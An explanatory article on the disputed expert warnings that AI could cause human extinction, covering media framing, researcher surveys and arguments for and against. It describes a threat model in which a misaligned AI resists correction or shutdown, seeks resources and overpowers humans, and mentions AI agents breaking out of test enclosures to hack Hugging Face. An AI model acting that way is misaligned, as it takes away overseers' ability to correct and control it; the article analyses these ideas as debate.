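# Divided expert warnings about AI extinction risk, and how media framing shapes public concern

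## What the warnings claim and how they reach the public

Since the mid-2010s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), company executives and public figures have warned that the technology could cause human extinction. Other researchers, some equally eminent, think the warnings are mistaken or harmful. The argument is about systems more powerful than any that exist today, so neither side can settle it by pointing to a past case. Few people can check the reasoning for themselves, and most learn of the dispute from the news.

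Leading AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Bengio likening the present course to "playing Russian roulette with humanity". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Credentials therefore do not help readers much in deciding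 whom to believe. Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that press coverage also leaves its audience "uncomfortably short on answers".

### The claim and the reply

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Speakers often leave out the second part or switch between the two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found people on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" almost interchangeably. They proposed keeping "existential" for extinction, since the public argument is mostly about that, although philosophers also count a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers. Headlines mix the two as well. Chivers (2026), headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic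 researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted a researcher whose stated fear was "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could lose control of the world to machines and still survive, so the same person may give quite different odds to the two outcomes.

Those odds are nicknamed p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number means little without an outcome and a deadline. Hinton's 10% is for the death of everyone within ten years. Somebody who gives 10% to any existential catastrophe by 2100 is much less alarmed, yet the two figures look identical in print. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, an article in the newsletter Big Technology, dismisses all such percentages as guesswork presented as mathematics. The philosopher Price (2024) takes a milder view in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that risk managers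 routinely have to use imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement because they must make decisions and have nothing better.

Most of the warnings concern superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable, doing about as well as people across a wide range of tasks, though CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, treats the two as the same. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*.

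Swoboda and colleagues lay out the basic argument for extinction in five steps. First, people cannot specify exactly what they want, so a powerful system may pursue something its makers did not intend, much as King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Second, certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources, are useful whatever the system's goal is, so a capable system will probably adopt them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Third, an AI that can improve its own design may do so repeatedly and pass human ability in a short time. Fourth, when its developers notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or shut it down, it resists, because it cannot reach its goal if it is switched off. Fifth, a superintelligence would win that contest. The argument does not require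 the AI to be malicious. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine instructed to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paper clip factories.

Sceptics usually begin with motive. LeCun holds that the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution and does not follow from intelligence, and that engineers will give AI systems specific objectives with guardrails built in. He also thinks that today's language models have no understanding of the real world, so an imminent superintelligence built on them is an illusion. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* sets out both points. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants that superintelligent machines will presumably arrive one day, but asks how motive and intelligence together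 would lead to the death of every human being, and says he has never seen a careful answer. The objection about language models weakens as the models improve, while the objections about motive and means would stand even if superintelligence arrived next year. Defenders of the extinction argument can reply to LeCun that it never assumed an urge to dominate, only a goal and the means to achieve it. Much then depends on whether engineers can build guardrails that hold against a system cleverer than they are.

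People could also cause extinction by using AI to make a weapon, which would require neither superintelligence nor a misaligned goal. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which a repurposed drug-design system generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Human misuse seems to trouble the public more than AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

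The warnings have reached the public in four main waves:

- 2014–15: Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other well-known figures described AI as a possible threat to human existence.
- Spring 2023: An open letter asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- October 2025: A further open statement asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
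- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) soon listed nine experts with similar warnings.

### What happens to a warning on the way

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects, causes or remedies stand out more than others. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If a journalist presents the hack as machines slipping out of control, the remedy seems to be a slowdown, but if the journalist blames "leaky and horribly designed" test enclosures, as LeCun does, the remedy seems to be better engineering.

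The amount of coverage alone can also matter. Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. For example, a month of front pages about extinction might move AI up voters' list of problems without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

Many people who lack time or expertise form their opinions from elite cues, which are signals from politicians, experts or celebrities. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence, and that President Trump rejected the idea. A voter who had never heard of AI alignment could pick a side just by knowing which politician held which position.

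The social amplification of risk is a broader theory of how media, experts and institutions enlarge or shrink a risk as the public perceives it. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) applied the theory to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. It found that the perceived danger of AI was mostly existential risk, and that this perception became popular after the last quarter of 2014 because experts took public positions, not because of any actual disaster. Twitter users are only part of the public, but the finding suggests that extinction risk is unusual. A reactor accident or a plane crash draws attention without anyone's help, whereas extinction has no earlier instance to report, so attention to the risk depends heavily on the standing of whoever gives the warning.

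### Possible, likely, worrying, important

A person can think human extinction from AI is possible without thinking it likely, think it likely without worrying about it from day to day, and worry about it while ranking other problems higher. Reports of opinion on the subject often don't distinguish between these attitudes.

Many Americans think AI could cause human extinction but consider it unlikely. In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked US adults for the probability that this would happen by 2100. It estimated that only 13% of the population would say there was no chance. The most common answer was around 1%. The median was 15%, and a minority who gave very high figures raised the mean to 26%. An editor could accurately report either that most Americans think AI could end humanity or that their most common estimate of the chance is about 1%, and the two reports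 would leave readers with opposite impressions.

In an April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities deliberately asked about worry separately from likelihood. Roughly seven in ten people said they worried a little or not at all in daily life about negative effects of AI of any kind. A YouGov poll shortly before had asked how "concerned" people were that AI might end the human race, and 46% said very or somewhat. Respondents could have taken "concerned" to mean how likely they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Quinnipiac University's 2026 poll has the same ambiguity. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a total that may include both people who feel anxious about it and people who consider it unlikely but terrible.

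Researchers use "salience" to mean how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks among other concerns. When Rethink Priorities asked in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% nuclear war. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 74% for petrol and energy prices and 73% for food and consumer goods. AI as an economic issue ranked below the cost of living, but Pew did not ask about extinction, so its poll does not show where that fear ranks.

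People can think AI might cause extinction and still object to ranking that risk highly. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, objectors rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction in 23.4% of their answers, while in many others they argued that different threats were more imminent. Someone who thinks extinction is possible can also hold a related objection, the distraction hypothesis, which is that talk of AI extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

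An unlikely risk can also deserve a high rank. Price argues that the worse the potential disaster, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By Price's rough figures, commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the species. The obvious objection is that this reasoning lets anyone win any argument by naming a large enough catastrophe. Price replies that the estimated probabilities for AI are far from tiny. That is true of many of them, but the reply relies on estimates that sceptics call guesswork.

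Coverage of one poll shows how easily the distinctions are lost. In mid-September 2026 the firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults, on behalf of Politico, how great a risk AI posed of destroying humanity. According to The Blaze, 17% said it would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze's headline described this as what most people think AI "could do". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported it as fear, which the question had not measured. Even as a statement about risk, "majority" is accurate only if it includes the 26% who chose "moderate"; without them the total is 37%.

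### From estimate to concern

A researcher's judgement about extinction risk reaches the public through an estimate, a speaker and media coverage, and each can change the message. In September 2026 Hubinger wrote on X, in support of Coxon, that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Within about a day, a BBC presenter had put that figure to Hinton, a Nobel laureate, whose qualified agreement gave it far more authority. Hinton also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", but NDTV's headline included only the 10%. Headlines can simplify sceptics' views too. Fortune's headline applied LeCun's phrase "zero concerns" to human extinction. In Forlini's article, he used it about recent incidents with rogue AI agents, although his view of extinction is much the same.

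Marcus also argues that Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, could testify to what people there believed but had no special knowledge of how a war between humans and machines would go. Marcus thinks the media too rarely distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge.

The hardest link to establish is whether coverage raises public concern. The CAIS statement made headlines between Rethink Priorities' two 2023 polls, but the share of Americans who worried about AI at most a little barely changed, and was 68% in the second poll. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on mobilising the public, argues that direct talk of extinction will not build the movement campaigners need. Neither point proves that coverage has no effect. People who already fear AI may well read more about it, so a correlation between reading and fear could run in either direction.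 Only experiments that randomly assign people different messages can separate the two explanations.

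## How researchers' estimates of extinction risk are measured

Hinton's 10% is the opinion of one famous person. Most AI researchers never appear in the news, so learning what they think requires surveying a large number of them. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The widely repeated claim that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction comes from its 2023 survey. A team at University College London (UCL) later asked researchers a different question and reported that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two findings sound contradictory, and each team has criticised the other's methods.

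### Whom AI Impacts asked

In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2021 to take a survey, and 738 did. For the 2023 survey, it added three more conferences and a journal, and tried to contact everyone who had published in any of these six venues in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported the results, first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then in a peer-reviewed version published in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).

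AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the names on its list, and that 18,459 of the addresses worked. The team first offered $50 to about a thousand authors and nothing to another thousand. More of the group offered money replied, so the team extended the offer to everyone. By 24 October 2023, 2,778 researchers had answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting or deterring people with strong views about extinction.

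AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ*, a defence of the method by project leader Katja Grace, describes those results as "coming soon". Researchers were still working with the 2023 answers in November 2026. Those answers record what respondents thought in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and opinion may have changed a good deal since.

### What the questions said

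AI Impacts asked all respondents a broad question about the long run. It told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

A computer also randomly assigned each respondent one of three narrower questions. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first, the cause was "future AI advances", and in the second it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third had the same cause as the first but added a deadline, "within the next 100 years".

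| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

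All of these estimates cover outcomes besides extinction. The three narrower questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so they measure existential risk, and the broad one gives extinction only as an example. AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, but that the fraction may be low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. It is therefore imprecise to say that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction.

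The answers are also not quite consistent. In both 2022 and 2023, respondents who were asked about loss of control of AI ending or disempowering humanity gave higher figures than those who were asked about AI advances doing so in any way. Loss of control is only one of those ways, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. A specific story often seems more probable than the general event that contains it, perhaps because it is easier to picture. The broad question should have the highest figure, because it covers any extremely bad outcome and respondents answer it assuming that very capable machines will exist. Its mean is the lowest, possibly because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, four of which were not disasters.

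The medians did not change between 2022 and 2023, but the mean estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. A writer could have cited the last two measures to report that researchers had grown calmer during the year of ChatGPT, or the medians to report that nothing had changed.

### Four headlines from ten answers

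An invented example shows why a single survey yields such different figures. Suppose ten researchers put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90 percent.

- **Median:** the two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5%.
- **Mean:** the answers add up to 142, and dividing by ten gives 14.2%.
- **Share at 5% or above:** six of the ten, or 60%.
- **Share at 10% or above:** four of the ten, or 40%.

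An editor could truthfully write that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, that researchers on average put it at 14%, that most researchers see at least a one-in-twenty chance, or that four in ten see at least a one-in-ten chance. One researcher's answer of 90% makes up nearly two-thirds of the sum used to calculate the mean. If that researcher had answered 10% instead, the mean would drop to 6.2% and the other three figures would not change.

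In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) re-examined the 1,321 answers to the question about future AI advances and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up to 16.2%, more than three times the median.

The median and the mean are both valid summaries of the researchers' estimates. The median describes the researcher in the middle and doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. The mean is the overall probability that someone would arrive at if they didn't know which of the ten researchers to believe and gave each equal weight. It comes to 14.2%, which includes a one-in-ten chance that the researcher who said 90% is the one to believe. Whether equal weighting is sensible depends on whether the researchers at the extremes know something the others don't, and the survey can't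 settle that.

A small difference in answers can also change the median a lot. The 2023 median was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control, although the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was similar, at 47% in the first case and 51% in the second. Hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%, so those four percentage points were enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

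Kauk also put the question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for the odds may think there is an agreed figure, even though the researchers' answers cover almost the whole scale.

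### Leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion.

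That complaint is accurate about the broad question, but the three narrower ones do not contain that assumption, so a researcher who thought human-level machines impossible could answer 0%. The broad question also produced the lowest mean of the four. On the order of topics, AI Impacts replies that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

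A more general form of Dietterich's objection is harder to answer. A person who has never thought about extinction will usually give a percentage if asked, and asking for one implies that the possibility deserves a number. Grace and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case from a forecasting tournament, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after they saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

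AI Impacts doubts that its respondents were so suggestible. It argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. It also notes that, to its knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave slightly higher figures than the rest, even though they had presumably come across other small probabilities. These are good arguments against the idea that respondents typed the wrong number, but weaker ones against the idea that they had no settled number before taking the survey.

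Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. One version of the question did outline a mechanism, and it drew the highest estimates, so more detail would not necessarily have made respondents more cautious.

Dietterich also doubts that many respondents carried out anything like a risk analysis, and the survey did not ask them to justify their figures. An inconsistency in their other answers supports his doubt. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they put the date at 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues report this gap of about 70 years themselves and warn that the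 forecasts are not a reliable guide to the truth. AI Impacts defends asking for forecasts for much the same reason as Price, that decisions have to rest on somebody's guesses. It adds that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### Who did not answer

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey, as she does most requests for work from strangers. She suggested to Scientific American that junior people and those eager to be heard would be more likely to reply. She also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have ranked the dangers differently.

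Critics of the AI Impacts surveys had suggested that people who found the extinction questions absurd might have given up halfway. In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that even if the 5% who left early were the least worried of all, and another 5% skipped the later extinction question because they were similarly unworried, adding them back would still leave the median risk estimate at 5%. It cannot make the same argument for 2022, when only 73% finished, although the medians were identical in both years.

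The larger gap is the 85% of researchers who did not take part. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of researchers at 5% or above would be about 9%, instead of the 58% found among respondents. That seems implausible, but the responses alone can't rule it out without evidence about the researchers who didn't take part.

AI Impacts compared public information on 589 of them with the same information on 369 people who had replied. Women, people in industry and highly cited authors were under-represented. Mitchell was therefore partly right about seniority, but the imbalance seems to have made little difference to the result. Among authors with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as in the whole sample. Among those with 20 or more years in their field, the share was lower, but still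 nearly half (48%).

AI Impacts separately analysed respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, which is the best evidence that the headline figure did not result from enthusiasts being more likely to respond. But if the median holds up because people who have barely considered the matter give the same answer, it owes less to expertise than the word "experts" implies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety.

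*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how a self-selected sample can answer. It reports responses to an adapted version of the question from people who had come to a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. Self-selection explains only part of the difference, because they were a different population answering in a different format more than two years later. Still, a survey mostly of people drawn to the topic would probably not have a median of 5%.

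Surveys by other teams provide a rough check and suggest a real but uncertain concern among a minority of researchers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 machine-learning researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. In another survey, from 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The questions are worded too differently to average the results.

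### Who paid

AI Impacts received money for the survey from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy has supported effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and now treats AI as a leading threat to human survival. Critics quoted in Scientific American suspect that this connection influenced the survey's questions.

Grace answers that this kind of work has been easy to fund, so there is little reason to flatter anyone. Much of the money went on the $50 payments, which were meant to attract people with no interest in the subject. AI Impacts says it would be odd to spend around $100,000 reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. In 2022 the group also sent invitations with different organisations' logos and saw no systematic difference in response, though it admits this was not a careful experiment.

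These replies address the suspicion that someone distorted the results, but not the milder suspicion that funders who care about extinction pay for surveys about it while surveys on other dangers are never done. The survey answers couldn't reveal that kind of influence, because it affects which subjects are surveyed.

### What UCL asked instead

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction. In their view, this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risks. They wanted researchers to describe their concerns in their own words.

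The UCL team began with 43,325 papers that researchers posted in an online archive under four AI-related headings between January 2020 and February 2024. It picked 99,516 of the 165,226 authors at random and emailed them, with two reminders and no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. People started 7,595 questionnaires and completed 5,318, and the team analysed 4,260.

One item was the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which drew 3,718 answers. The researchers tried sorting the answers with software but found the results unhelpful, so they sorted them by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and proposed 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer up to three.

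No single worry dominated the answers. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of them, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, less often than hype (5.1%).

The 3% figure depends partly on how the coders defined their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The AI Impacts question groups permanent disempowerment with extinction, and many people who write that they fear losing control of AI presumably have something drastic in mind. Adding these four categories to the 3% gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several. Even then, nearly nine in ten researchers named something else. Karanam, who did most of the coding, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement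 shaped the categories, and says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because of the larger group worried about control.

The UCL survey has more respondents than AI Impacts' but is less likely to represent the field. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts points out that the team reported no effort to measure or reduce non-response bias and left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The UCL team says it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent box, and it assumes some self-selection. AI Impacts' sample is probably the better guide to the views of authors at the top machine-learning conferences. UCL's covers a wider range of people, including scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study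 it.

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will end or permanently disempower humanity, and a 95% chance that it will fill the next few elections with false videos. AI Impacts asks for the probability of the catastrophe, so the researcher would answer 5%. UCL asks for the researcher's single biggest worry, so the answer would be false videos. If a hundred researchers held these views, their answers would be consistent even though the AI Impacts median would be 5% and nobody would name existential risk to UCL.

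When the AI Impacts survey asked 1,345 respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh of eleven by the number of respondents who thought it deserved extreme concern. The same population also gave a median estimate of 5% for the probability of an existential catastrophe.

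A researcher can put the risk at 5% and still be optimistic about AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

Asking for a probability can create an opinion on the spot, as Dietterich feared. An open question avoids this because it suggests no answer, but it measures what comes to mind first, so it will miss a belief that someone holds sincerely but seldom thinks about. It also records only a person's chief worry. Karanam's article answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data, because UCL asked only whether existential risk was researchers' chief worry, not whether they were concerned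 about it. It would be just as wrong to take the AI Impacts figures as proof that half of all researchers live in fear of extinction. Asking the same people the open question and then the probability question would show how many of those who say 10% already had extinction on their minds.

In UCL's survey, 5% of researchers who regard artificial general intelligence (AGI) as inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who do not. Just over half the sample thought AGI was inevitable. In a smaller survey of 475 AAAI members, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Researchers who do not expect AGI soon have less reason to worry about what it might do, though the AAAI finding does not measure their views on extinction.

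## Why experts disagree about the risk

AI Impacts asked researchers who publish in the same places the same question, and even the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Worried researchers tend to suspect that sceptics have never properly read the arguments, while sceptics tend to suspect that worried researchers talk mostly to one another. The two sides may also expect different things of the technology, or disagree about which of them has to prove its case. Several studies since 2022 allow a rough test of these explanations, and ignorance of the arguments explains less of the disagreement than one might expect.

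### What each side argues

The case for alarm rests largely on two ideas. Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, stresses that people cannot state exactly what they want, a problem he illustrates with the story of King Midas. Nick Bostrom adds the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that capable systems with very different goals will tend to avoid shutdown, gather resources and protect those goals. For example, a system told to cut a city's electricity bill and one told to write novels would both have a reason to avoid shutdown, because neither could finish its task if someone switched it off.

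People who accept both ideas still estimate the risk differently. Hinton's figure is 10% within a decade. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Nate Soares, a writer on AI risk, believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. The two ideas describe a danger but leave open how well safeguards will work and how much time people will have to build them, so estimates can vary widely.

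LeCun, whose estimate is effectively zero, denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate and expects engineers to build adequate guardrails. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the destruction of humanity by AI "very unlikely and speculative" in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. A defender of the extinction argument would answer that a system can know what people value without pursuing it.

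Marcus is sceptical that AI will cause human extinction, but he still considers it dangerous. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that predictions of imminent AGI were badly wrong and gave AI companies free publicity. He also warns in the essay that governments are using unreliable AI systems in war, which could lead to thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths.

Another group of sceptics regards AI as a "normal technology", a phrase the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made popular. They think AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet, but that it will spread only as fast as companies, laws and habits change, and that people will keep control of it. The political commentator Hanania makes a late-2026 version of this argument in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He accepts that those who predicted very fast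 improvement in AI were right, but treats the prediction that AI will transform the world as a separate claim, and asks where the growth and the job losses are.

Hinton's best-known failed forecast fits this view. In 2016 he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. An opinion article, Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), reports that he now calls the prediction "way early". He says that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients. By his count, there are about a hundred federally approved systems for reading scans, but radiologists have not been replaced. The example is weaker evidence about extinction, because hospitals decide whether to adopt a scan reader, whereas the extinction argument concerns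 a system that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested whether ignorance helps explain the disagreement. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

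The answers formed two clusters, though many respondents held a mixture of the two views. Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. Those with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. According to Field's abstract, 78% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the results section gives 77%) and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

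Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the other 63% included people who had heard the term but knew nothing more. The abstract is therefore wrong that only 21% had "heard of" it.

Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety research tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the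 variation in the answers.

Even a much stronger correlation would not establish the cause. Scepticism could come first, since someone who finds the idea of rogue AI absurd has little reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary. A person's job could also produce both the knowledge and the concern. About 9% of the sample worked in AI safety, and most of them came from the fellowship programme through which Field ran the study. They need the terms for their work, and many presumably chose it because they were worried. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

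People can also know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half of the respondents (51%) expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, more than twice as many as knew the term well. The most concerned people were slightly less familiar with mainstream machine learning. If the first correlation proved that ignorance causes scepticism, this one would prove that ignorance also causes alarm.

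An experiment gets around these problems, and Field included a small one. A computer randomly assigned each respondent a short passage to read:

- Russell's summary of the alignment problem
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, about dangerous technologies in general
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future
- a WIRED article on AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, for comparison

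After reading the passage, respondents rated the nine statements again. They were very slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant and was similar for every passage. Only 87 people completed the second rating, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes also gives people much less knowledge than they would have if they knew the subject well.

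### Two months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

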